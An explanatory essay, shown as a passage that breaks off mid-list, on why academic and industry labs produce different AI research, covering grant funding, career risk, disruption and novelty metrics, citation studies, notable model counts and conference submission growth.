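# Why industry and academic laboratories produce different kinds of AI research

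## How universities and companies pay for research, and what the dispute is about

Academic and industry labs do most of the world's research on artificial intelligence. An academic lab is a university research group led by a professor. Students do most of the work, and grants cover most of the cost. An industry lab is a research group inside a company, which employs the researchers and funds their work from its revenue or its investors' money. The two produce noticeably different work, and people disagree about why.

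One explanation, the careerist critique, is that academics choose projects to advance their careers and so make small, predictable improvements to established methods, while companies care whether the result works. The usual reply is that companies abandon failing projects sooner than universities do, which would make a university the better place to pursue a very uncertain idea. Both accounts are about incentives, which depend on who pays researchers, on what evidence, and what happens to them when a project fails.

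This example follows the same project at a university and at a company. A researcher has an idea for a training method that would let a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learn new facts after its training ends without losing old ones. In this example, the idea has a one-in-five chance of working. The university is American, and the details differ in other countries.

### The project in a university

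The professor needs money for a student and for computing, and would usually ask the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, mostly outside medicine. Under its standing call for proposals, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), NSF pays up to $1 million for a project lasting up to four years. Typical projects get $150,000 to $250,000 a year, and a professor may join at most two such proposals in any twelve months. A program officer, a scientist or engineer on NSF's staff, collects expert reviews and recommends to a division director whether to fund the proposal.

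All of these people judge a written proposal, which explains what the professor wants to do, how, and how anyone will know whether it worked. NSF asks reviewers whether the ideas are original or "potentially transformative", and also whether the plan is well reasoned and the team well qualified. These criteria conflict when an idea has a one-in-five chance of working, because the more original the method, the less the professor can show in advance that the plan is sound.

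NSF program officers now have more room to use their own judgement. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo sent to NSF staff after a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, lowered the normal minimum from three outside reviews to two, let an NSF employee write one of them in rare cases, and allowed officers to recommend an award without a panel discussion. This could help or hurt an unusual proposal, depending on the officer.

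Most proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) fail. Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)* cites the agency's financial report, which lists 8,377 new awards from 43,532 proposals, or 19 percent. NSF has since made fewer awards. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 the agency had made about 6,200 awards for the year, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The terms of its grants may be changing too. In August 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities that mix long awards for ambitious research with quick, short grants to test promising ideas.

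If the professor wins the grant and the method then fails, the immediate consequences are small. The professor must send NSF a report each year and another at the end, and the agency withholds future money if one is missing, but it has no similar penalty for a disappointing result. The failure hurts the professor at the next proposal, when new reviewers ask how well qualified the team is. Funding also used to be nearly guaranteed once awarded, but the Trump administration's mass cancellations of existing grants, which Quinn describes, have made it less certain.

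The professor hands the work to a doctoral student, whose pay comes out of the grant. This is the only step in the university where the person in charge can watch the research happen. An adviser who meets the student every week sees the code and the failed runs, and can tell bad luck from idleness. Some advisers don't meet their students that often. In *The Prestige Flywheel*, Milanfar, who spent fifteen years in university engineering departments before moving to industry, complains that star professors with second jobs at companies are rarely around.

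Even an attentive adviser can only vouch for a student in a letter, but future employers look for papers. In some areas of computing a doctorate yields two or three papers, while students in other areas publish several a year, according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments. Where a doctorate yields only two papers, a student can lose half the thesis if one project fails.

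Computing researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the prestigious ones can reject more than four in five papers. NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious in machine learning. Under its rules for the main programme (NeurIPS, 2026), the student and professor submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, with code if they wish. Reviewers, who are other researchers, score it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall mark from 1 to 6. The student and professor may reply to the reviews but not revise the paper. An area chair, who oversees the reviewers, then decides with a senior area chair whether to accept it. The organisers wrote in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that area chairs' judgement "largely determines our program".

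These people see only the result, not how unlikely success was at the start or which variants the student tried and dropped. A failed project can in principle still be submitted, because the conference has one category for negative results and another for high-risk ideas with preliminary evidence. The organisers also tell area chairs to encourage risk and not to expect a new approach to beat the best existing systems at once. But the standard for both categories is deliberately high. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines require a negative result to rest on deeper analysis than a single disappointing experiment and to contradict something widely believed in the field. Most specialists expected this method to fail, so its failure doesn't qualify.

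A new professor in the United States usually has about six years before the university decides on tenure, a permanent post, and one who is turned down normally has to leave. The decision involves senior colleagues in the department, outside experts who write letters, and a university-wide committee, some of whose members cannot follow the work. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* require an active research programme that goes beyond the dissertation and treat peer-reviewed publications as an important part of the case. Under the guidelines, the department also sends the college's committee guidance from the Computing Research Association (CRA) so that its members understand what a conference paper is worth.

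That guidance puts less emphasis on papers than one might expect. Amato and colleagues want universities to credit software, datasets and benchmarks as well, and an earlier CRA memo advises judging senior professors on quality over quantity and giving them incentives to take more risk. Committees may vote differently in practice. Tenure lets professors pursue risky projects that may fail, but the students who would carry them out still need papers.

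### The same project in a company

In a company, a project starts when a manager lets a researcher spend a few weeks on an idea, with no need to send a proposal to anyone outside. The manager sees the code and the abandoned attempts as they happen, and remembers what the researcher did last year. The manager therefore knows about as much about the researcher's work as a good doctoral adviser would, and far more than a grant reviewer.

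Training experiments on large models also need clusters of specialised chips that many teams want at once, so companies allocate computing to projects much as outside funders award grants. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a reprint from the Financial Times, reports that researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology. People close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that work outside language models often lost out, but the company's chief research officer rejected that account. The executives can know the applicant and look at early results. They also know what the company plans to sell next, and they weigh the idea against every other use of the same chips.

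A company's allocation of computing differs from a grant in two ways that seem important. A professor whom NSF turns down can apply to a foundation or another agency, or to NSF again next year, whereas a company researcher with no allocation has to persuade the same few people or change employer. A grant also runs for years, while executives can move computing to another team as soon as a competitor releases a stronger model.

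If the method works, the company can put it into a product, publish it, do both or do neither. Research leaders, and often lawyers, read a paper before it goes out. Unlike conference reviewers, they know who wrote it and have reason to ask what a competitor would learn from it, so a method that gives a model an advantage may never be published. Papers that are released go through the same conference review as everyone else's. Company interests may also shape the work earlier on. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reports that some industry observers worry corporate backing can distort how newly hired professors approach their research.

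Industry researchers receive a salary, a bonus and, at many companies, shares. Managers set the size of the award, but the value of the shares depends on how the whole company performs, so a researcher whose method failed can still be well paid if the company has a good year.

When the method fails, the project usually ends, the chips go to someone else and the researcher joins another team. Changing teams isn't necessarily a punishment or a sign of failure. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a Financial Times report that Google had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within the past year, although the protein-structure prediction program had won a Nobel Prize. A Google vice-president replied that the company's science teams had widened their scope and kept their direction. A failed project can also lead to a poor performance rating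 or a layoff, which a company can carry out in weeks.

### Project risk and career risk

"Risk" has two meanings in this argument. Project risk is the chance that a project yields nothing usable or publishable. Career risk is the chance that the researcher will lose a job, funding or standing over a failed project.

The training method has a project risk of 80 percent in either setting, but the career risk differs. If an assistant professor with few papers and a tenure review in eighteen months tries it and fails, the chance of losing the job might be 50 percent. If a company researcher fails and her manager will simply find her something else to do, the chance of lasting harm is perhaps 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the comparison could easily be reversed if the professor already had tenure and the company researcher were on a team that executives were thinking of closing.

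Tolerance for failure is the extent to which an employer or funder keeps supporting people whose projects have failed. Its purpose is to let people take on very risky projects with little risk to their careers.

### Old corporate laboratories and new ones

"Industry" covers at least two different arrangements. One is the central corporate laboratory, which a company keeps apart from the divisions that make its products. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, is the best-known example, and RCA and IBM also had such laboratories. Physics World's *What made Bell Labs special?* (2012), a review of Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory*, says that monopoly profits from telephone service paid for top scientists. In the laboratory's best decades, the 1940s to the 1970s, these scientists neither taught nor applied for grants, though the company expected them to contribute to its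 product lines.

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. It sells the output of its research more or less directly, against rivals who may have something better within months. Bell Labs, by contrast, was supported by AT&T's telephone customers, who kept paying whatever the lab produced that year. Google DeepMind falls partly in between, because its parent company has a large advertising business to support it. It is hard to generalise about company research, because a researcher's position at Bell Labs in 1955 may differ from one at OpenAI today as much as either differs from a professor's.

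### The three claims

The dispute comes down to three claims, each of which needs more to be true than its supporters usually spell out.

One claim is that academic careers reward incremental work, while industry rewards results. *AI won't fix a broken system*, in The Biologist, argues that a scientist gets "one shot" to prove a research programme before the tenure review and so picks safe projects that reliably yield papers. Milanfar makes the same complaint about AI, where research jobs in both universities and companies depend mainly on acceptance at top conferences. The claim holds only if committees and employers judge papers mostly by number and venue, and if incremental projects get into those venues more reliably than ambitious ones. Researchers must also be choosing small projects for that reason, and not because they can't afford larger ones. The half about industry needs separate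 evidence that companies reward results in a way that makes it worthwhile for a researcher to try something hard.

The dispute is also about what counts as a result. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) objects that people who call academic work irrelevant assume that research matters only if it helps a company. Much of his lab's work is deliberately not meant to help companies, including methods that let scattered communities train powerful models together. It is fairer to judge research by its major advances, meaning results that change what many later researchers or engineers do, whoever they work for.

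One claim is that companies tolerate fewer failures than universities. Testing this requires comparing projects of equal risk. For the claim to be true, companies would have to stop such projects sooner or treat the people who worked on them worse afterwards. These don't always go together. A company might close a project after a month and keep everyone on staff, while a university might let one run for five years and then deny the professor tenure. If the complaint is that companies stop projects too early, some of the abandoned projects would also have to be ones that would have succeeded. Otherwise, the companies were just quicker to recognize dead ends.

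Both sides can cite Bell Labs as evidence of which setting produces major advances. It belonged to a company, yet Physics World compares a job there to one at a research university, but with better pay and equipment. Gertner credits its record to a rich exchange of ideas and argues that competition is better at producing incremental improvements than huge advances. The history of the great corporate laboratories can settle the question only if their famous inventions are more than a handful of successes that people remember because they succeeded, if the laboratories outdid universities of the same period that had comparable money and people, and if companies in general can supply whatever made the laboratories work. Bell Labs had the profits of a telephone monopoly, which companies in general do not have.

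## How the research differs when it is measured

The careerist critique assumes that academic labs produce mostly incremental work. Several groups have compared academic and company output using data on papers and AI models. The most detailed comparison is *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The results depend a good deal on which of four qualities the researchers measured.

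Impact is how much later researchers use a piece of work, usually measured by the citations it collects in its first few years. Novelty is how far the work departs from what people had tried before. Disruption is how far it replaces the older work it built on, so that later researchers stop referring to that work. Technical performance is how well the resulting system does its job, usually measured on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems.

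A paper can easily score high on novelty and low on citations or benchmark performance, or the reverse. If the training method from the earlier example borrowed ideas from neuroscience and database design, it would be novel even if only ten people ever cited it. A company could also run an ordinary method on fifty times as many chips, beat every benchmark and collect thousands of citations without a new idea in the paper. Calling research "incremental" means that it lacks novelty or disruption, so the fact that companies build the best models doesn't show that academic work is incremental.

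### The disruption index

Funk and Owen-Smith proposed the disruption index, D, in 2017. It starts from one published paper, the focal paper, and sorts the later papers that cite it or anything in its reference list:

- a is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- b is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

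The index is then D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Suppose the training method works, and over the next five years 60 papers cite it but not the older methods it built on, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the older methods. D is then (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4. The 60 papers raise D because their authors apparently saw no need to mention the older methods. D would be 1 if all 100 papers cited only the new method, and −1 if all 100 cited both.

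Most papers score close to zero, as Wu, Wang and Evans found in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an early version of the study that made the index popular. One reason is that c can get very large. Suppose the training-method paper also cited a famous paper on language models, and that 30 of the 60 later papers cite the famous paper too, as do 900 papers unrelated to the method. Now a is 30, b is 50 and c is 920, so D is −20 / 1,000, or −0.02. The score has gone from clearly disruptive to neutral, although the method is just as good.

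*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that this problem distorts comparisons between groups. In about 47 million publications, the average D falls steeply as reference lists get longer, turns negative at around 11 references and levels off near zero after about 30. Larger teams cite more references, so they score lower. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the larger teams scored as more disruptive.

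Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) disagree in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. In 9.4 million journal articles, they found no consistent link between D and the number of references among teams of the same size. With the number of references held constant, articles by larger teams were still more likely to fall in the lowest 5 percent of D.

They also object to Huang and Xie's alternative, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. Most references are rarely cited, and these raise the average. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100, at least 900 of the paper's citations come from papers that don't cite that reference, so its score against that reference is at least 0.8. Of 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes, 107 had a negative D, and 106 of those had a positive score under the alternative.

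This dispute is about team size, but it also matters for comparing universities with companies. If company teams are larger than academic teams, or cite more papers, that might explain some of the difference in D between the two.

The Nobel papers also show that a low D need not mean minor work. In 1995 one group of physicists cooled rubidium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that appears close to absolute zero. Soon afterwards Davis and colleagues made one from sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. Their paper has a D of −0.55 because later authors cite it together with the rubidium paper. The sodium work shared in the 2001 Nobel Prize. Lin and colleagues call such papers developmental. They build on an established result, as incremental papers do, but improve on it greatly.

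### Atypicality

Liang and colleagues measure a paper's novelty by its atypicality, which is how unusual the combinations of work in its reference list are. For each pair of journals or conferences the paper cites, they compare how often the pair occurs across the literature with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts, is a z-score. If two venues appear together 40 times, and random shuffling would give an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the z-score is (40 − 100) / 20, or −3, which means the pair is unusual.

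A paper with thirty references has hundreds of pairs of references. The median z-score measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the most unusual tenth of its pairs measures its atypicality. The two measures are separate because a paper can cite mostly standard sources and one unusual one. Liang and colleagues reverse the sign of atypicality in their statistical models so that a higher number means a more novel paper.

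A paper's atypicality score reflects where its ideas came from, which is only loosely related to how original they are. One highly atypical paper that Liang and colleagues highlight applies Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, to chest X-rays. It scores well because it cites both statistics and radiology, though a specialist might still regard it as a sensible application of a known method. Their example of a high-impact paper introduced Adam, which became one of the most widely used procedures for adjusting a neural network during training.

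There is some direct evidence against using a paper's references to measure its novelty. For *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019), Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed people who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and asked whether the potential of those papers was visible in what they cited. The answers were a first hint that it isn't.

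### Citations and novelty in AI papers

Liang and colleagues collected AI conference papers published between 1995 and 2020 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database, and grouped the conferences into five subfields, including computer vision and robotics. They then sorted the papers by whether their authors, at the time of writing, were all academics, all company researchers, or a mix of the two. All-academic teams wrote most of the papers.

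A paper counted as highly cited if it ranked in the top 10 percent of papers from its year by citations five years after publication. Among papers from 2015, those by company teams were 74 percent more likely to be highly cited than those by academic teams. Company teams also led within each subfield and when compared with academic teams whose members had similar citation records.

Academic papers, by contrast, score higher on novelty. In 2020 their median atypicality was 2.8 times that of company papers, and they had been both more atypical and less conventional since about 2010. The ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, because atypicality is measured with z-scores, which can be negative or close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero can make a small gap look large.

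Other factors could explain either difference. Company teams might have more experienced members, for example, or work in subfields where papers get more citations. Liang and colleagues therefore fitted a series of statistical models, adding controls for team size, the authors' years of experience and citation records, the year and the subfield. The table gives the estimated effect of each type of team before and after these controls. The citation figures are on a logarithmic scale and cover the first three years after publication.

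| Team | Citations, no controls | Citations, all controls | Novelty, no controls | Novelty, all controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | −0.225 | −0.170 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Company | 0.038 | 0.014 | −15.6 | −11.5 |
| Mixed | 0.263 | 0.156 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Both gaps shrink after the controls, but they remain. If the citation figures use the natural logarithm, company papers got about 30 percent more citations than academic papers before the controls and about 20 percent more after them. The novelty gap narrows from 26 points to 21. Novelty differs more by subfield than by employer. Robotics papers score 46 points higher than papers on natural language processing, the subfield that deals with text.

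Teams that mixed company and academic researchers got the most citations, but they did not combine the two sides' strengths. When the first and last authors, who usually lead the work, were both from companies, the papers resembled company papers, with many citations and low novelty. When both were academics, the papers were novel but got fewer citations. The project's leaders seem to determine what kind of research it is.

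The more novel papers were cited less, which is surprising because earlier work across the sciences had found that novel papers tend to do well, sometimes after a slow start. Liang and colleagues found that the academic papers didn't catch up later. The team suggests that AI moves so fast that a paper nobody notices early is soon obsolete, or that academic ideas spread through other papers that get the credit.

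Industry funding is also associated with more citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and sorted them by the funders they acknowledge. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of papers with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. A professor with a company grant counts as industry-funded, so this isn't simply a comparison of employers. Companies may also prefer to fund researchers who are already widely cited.

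Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers cite more recent work and favour other industry-funded papers. Liang and colleagues likewise found that company teams favour papers by other company teams. Citing from a smaller pool makes unusual combinations less likely, so some of the novelty gap could come from citation habits, even if the ideas are equally original.

### Conflicting results on disruption

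Liang and colleagues found that the average disruption score, D, was 42 percent higher for company papers than for academic papers. This is the weakest of their main results. D averages close to zero, so a small absolute difference can be a large percentage. They also report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic of 2.75 corresponds to about 0.006. More importantly, they used models with controls to test the gaps in citations and novelty but not the gap in disruption, so it is unknown whether that gap would remain after adding controls.

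A newer analysis agrees with Liang and colleagues on citations but reached the opposite result on disruption. In *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, an undergraduate project at the University of Hong Kong, Chow and Poon examined 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. They estimated how likely papers from each sector were to rank in the top 10 percent for their year on each measure. Company papers had a 19.3 percent chance on citations, compared with 9.4 percent for academic papers. On disruption, academic papers had a 10.3 percent chance and company papers 7.8 percent.

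The two studies differ enough that both could be right about their own data. Liang and colleagues compared averages for papers at selected conferences, while Chow and Poon looked at the top tenth of a much broader set. Broad sets contain many obscure papers, and an obscure paper can get a perfect score by accident. If only one later paper cites it, without citing any of its references, and nobody else cites those references either, then a is 1, b and c are 0, and D is 1. Academics write most papers and so probably most of the obscure ones, which may account for some of their lead. A student project is also less thorough than a full study. There is no reliable answer yet to whether company or academic AI papers are more disruptive.

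Another approach is to follow the same researchers as they change employers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after they moved from a university to a company. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), that study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers, and also found that the work became less disruptive.

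Company papers can get more citations on average even if researchers' work is cited less after they move to industry, because young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to move. Suppose the average academic paper gets 20 citations, and the researchers whom companies hire averaged 60 per paper before they moved and 40 afterwards. Company papers would then get twice as many citations as academic ones, even though every researcher's work had become less cited after the move. Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with the employer. If companies hire people just after their best work, the next papers will usually be less successful wherever they are written.

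The trend over time gives academics some support. Wu and colleagues catalogued 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive, and the large majority found that it is. AI research is one of the exceptions. One study in the catalogue found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and Liang and colleagues found a sharp rise in disruption after 2010 for academic, company and mixed teams. Another study found that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades, so the trend depends on the kind of output.

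### What happened after 2020

Liang and colleagues studied papers published through 2020, near the peak of company publishing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and reports that industry participation has declined markedly since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, company papers have documented the details needed to repeat an experiment better than academic papers have.

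*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of conference papers with authors from both industry and academia rose from 2018 until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that among AI preprints posted between 2021 and 2025, joint papers were only about a quarter to two-fifths as common as they would be if authors teamed up at random.

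Companies working alone also produce fewer of the most-cited papers than they did a few years ago. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Companies alone produced 17 of them in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. Academia produced the most in every year. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, as many as Stanford, so companies still play a large part in highly cited work through joint papers. The falling count could mean that company research is becoming less influential, but companies also withhold more of their findings than they did in 2020.

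### Notable models

The gap between industry and academia in technical performance is very large. Liang and colleagues counted who had built 173 notable language and vision models. Academia still produced most of the leading models around 2012, but in 2022 company teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two.

The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models released in 2025, of which 87 (91.6 percent) came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from elsewhere. Academia, however, accounted for 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5 percent for industry, according to the same report.

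The count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or collecting many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list isn't a census. The state-of-the-art criterion favours whoever can afford the largest training runs, which universities generally can't.

Model counts are good evidence of who can build the best systems but weak evidence of who had the ideas, because they credit only the organisation that trained each model. If a company builds a notable model on an idea from a doctoral thesis, the company gets one model in the count and the university gets none. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about citations, noting that academia often establishes the basic concepts that company labs then refine and apply.

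### What each side studies in AI safety

Companies and universities also choose different subjects. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. They covered five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions. That gave 1,527 company papers and 3,578 academic ones.

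About 16 percent of the company papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the academic ones. Companies concentrated on alignment, getting a model to behave as people intend, and on testing models, mostly before release. Academics gave much more attention to ethics and bias, such as models that make more errors about some groups of people than others.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where a released AI system could do harm. The areas were medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, copyright, accuracy, disclosure (such as audits), and behavioural effects such as persuasion and flattery. They found 67 company papers and 217 academic papers, which is 4 percent and 6 percent of each side's generative AI papers. A blog post summarising the study, the AI Disclosures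 Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly describes the 4 percent as a share of companies' safety work.

The relative gap between companies and universities is larger when accuracy research is left out, with shares of about 3 and 5 percent instead of 4 and 6 percent. Accuracy, which covers models' false statements and coding errors, was the one large area where companies did relatively more, with 24 papers against academia's 28. The widest gaps were in medicine (9 company papers against 53) and misinformation (8 against 53). Companies have an obvious commercial reason to reduce their chatbots' false statements, but less reason to publish studies of how their products spread false news.

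Strauss and colleagues explain it in roughly this way, and they may well be right, but the data are limited. Several of these counts are in single digits, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Nearly two-thirds of the company papers came from Google DeepMind, so the company results mostly reflect one company. The universities' share is also low, at 6 percent, even though professors have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't get records of how people use these systems, which would limit academic work in these areas whatever the incentives.

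Company papers in this sample averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278. These averages depend partly on what each side chooses to publish. A company that releases only its most important results will have a higher average than a university where every student needs papers to graduate.

### Is academic work incremental?

None of these measures directly tests whether a paper makes a small, predictable improvement to an established method. Atypicality comes closest, and academics score higher on it, even after the controls. But applying an established method to hospital images is a fairly safe way to get a paper, and it can score highly on atypicality. The result is good evidence that academics don't all work from the same narrow set of sources, but weaker evidence that they take risks.

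The citation gap is the best evidence for the critique, because it appears in several datasets and remains after the controls are applied. Its cause is less clear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people might cite papers from large companies because they seem more reliable. They also note that most industry researchers trained at universities, and citation data can't show how much of a company's success comes from that training.

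A company paper is more likely to be highly cited than an academic one, but academia probably still produces more highly cited papers because it publishes far more overall. Stanford HAI's 2024 figures attribute 681 of every 1,000 AI papers to academia and 115 to companies. At the rates Chow and Poon estimate, about 64 of the academic papers and 22 of the company papers would be highly cited. This comparison is rough because the data come from different years.

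Better citation measures also wouldn't capture projects that produce no papers. These include company work that stays secret and the projects academics never start because they are too risky, which the critique is largely about.

Researchers could still test one prediction of the critique with this kind of data. If students and professors avoid risk, academic papers should include fewer complete failures and fewer great successes than company papers on similar topics. If universities mainly lack money or visibility, their papers should get fewer citations across the whole range. Liang and colleagues compared averages, medians and the share of highly cited papers, which aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

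## The argument that academic careers reward incremental papers

The careerist critique assumes that jobs depend on papers, that reviewers prefer safe papers, and that researchers choose their projects accordingly. Any of these could be true without the next, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Data on finished papers can test only the critique's conclusion.

### Jobs depend on papers

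Milanfar argues that labs drift towards experiments that are sure to yield a paper because research jobs depend on acceptance at top conferences. He describes a flywheel in which famous labs attract students who would succeed anywhere, the professor gets credit for their success, and that credit attracts more such students. The students put up with little supervision because the professor's name and contacts will help them get hired. Nobody in such a lab gains much by spending two years on a hard question that may lead nowhere.

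Milanfar writes from experience and gives no data. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that papers drive academic careers. It tracks 12,611 American professors in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, their publication rate rose steeply until about the year before tenure and then stopped rising. The pattern was the same whether they got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so the break is tied to the tenure decision and not the researcher's age. Professors evidently believe that the tenure committee will count their papers.

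But if companies also hire by conference acceptances, the pressure isn't limited to academic careers. Milanfar thinks many students now start a doctorate mainly to get a well-paid job at a company such as Google or OpenAI, and those students would have the same reason to write safe papers as the ones who want to be professors. Companies would then be helping to cause the academic work that people in companies complain about. The difference between the two sectors would have to arise after hiring, when a manager can watch the work directly.

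A publication requirement doesn't in itself favor incremental papers, since a tenure committee could prefer one excellent paper to six ordinary ones. But a candidate whose ambitious project failed can look to the committee much like one who did very little, a problem economists call hidden action.

### What reviewers accept

Conference reviewers have far more to read than they used to. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) received 19,525 submissions this year, up 68 percent from 11,603 in 2025, and its acceptance rate fell from 32 to 27 percent. The number of reviewers grew by only 18 percent, although the conference doubled its area chairs. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 24.5 percent of them, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI received almost 29,000 for its 2026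 meeting. *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, concludes that a conference built around a carefully chosen set of papers can't work at that size.

The acceptance rates make the odds look somewhat worse than they are. In a retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) reports that authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers rejected 779 for breaking the rules, some for citing publications that don't exist. The conference accepted 39 percent of the 13,763 papers that got a decision.

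Submissions have also surged at arXiv, where researchers in computing, physics and mathematics post papers, often before peer review. They nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a temporary limit of two submissions a month per submitter from 1 October, explaining that AI tools have put in doubt the old practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap by having members take turns submitting. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

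Some researchers think the cap is a mistake. Avasthi (2026) argues that people who use AI tools and automated labs can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap makes the pace of publication depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. If she is right, part of the growth comes from real research being done faster, and a long list of papers is weaker evidence of careerism than it was five years ago.

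These numbers matter for the critique because, when papers take little work and acceptance is uncertain, researchers improve their chances by submitting many. The numbers are not evidence that reviewers prefer safe papers. Suppose the student from the earlier example, whose training method has a one-in-five chance of working, could instead finish four small, reliable projects in the same time, each with a 27 percent chance of acceptance. The chance that the conference accepts at least one is 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72 percent. The training method would give the student at most a 20 percent chance, even if reviewers were certain to accept it when it worked.

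The reviewers in this example have no bias against novelty. The small projects come out ahead because the student can do four of them and submit something from each. Together they yield about 1.1 accepted papers on average, so the ambitious project is the better choice only if employers value its success at more than five ordinary papers. Some employers probably do, and a failed ambitious project often leaves behind a smaller paper, so the advantage of small projects is less in practice. The example still suggests that the incentive to do small projects doesn't depend on reviewers being timid.

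The best experiment on whether reviewers mark down novel ideas comes from medicine. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at an American medical school in which 142 researchers each scored 15 proposals, drawn at random from a pool of 150. Applicants and reviewers were anonymous to each other. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, but they fell for the most novel fifth by enough to make the overall relationship negative. Reviewers also scored proposals close to their own expertise about one point lower on a ten-point scale.

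Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own territory and found none. Senior reviewers behaved like junior ones, and proposals that were both novel and close to the reviewer's field received no extra penalty. The researchers argue that experts undervalue unfamiliar ideas because they judge them with knowledge that doesn't quite fit.

The result on novelty is weaker than the result on expertise, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. It relies on the 689 of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs for which Boudreau and colleagues had enough information about the applicant to adjust for differences in quality. They also can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse bets. By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, cite work on 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human reviewers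 were more likely to select the proposals that people rated as novel, while the AI model GPT-4o was not.

There is some evidence that reviewers penalise very novel grant proposals, but little that they penalise very novel AI papers once the experiments have succeeded. Novelty is harder to defend in a proposal because, unlike a finished paper, a proposal has no results to support it. A novel method that demonstrably works may well be easier to publish in a prestigious venue than a small improvement.

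### How researchers choose projects

The most detailed study of whether scientists play safe covers biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the medical literature index of the US National Library of Medicine. They built a network in which two chemicals are linked once they have appeared in the same article, and divided it into clusters of closely related chemicals. Each link in a new article then belongs to one of five strategies:

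- A jump brings in a chemical that is not yet in the network.
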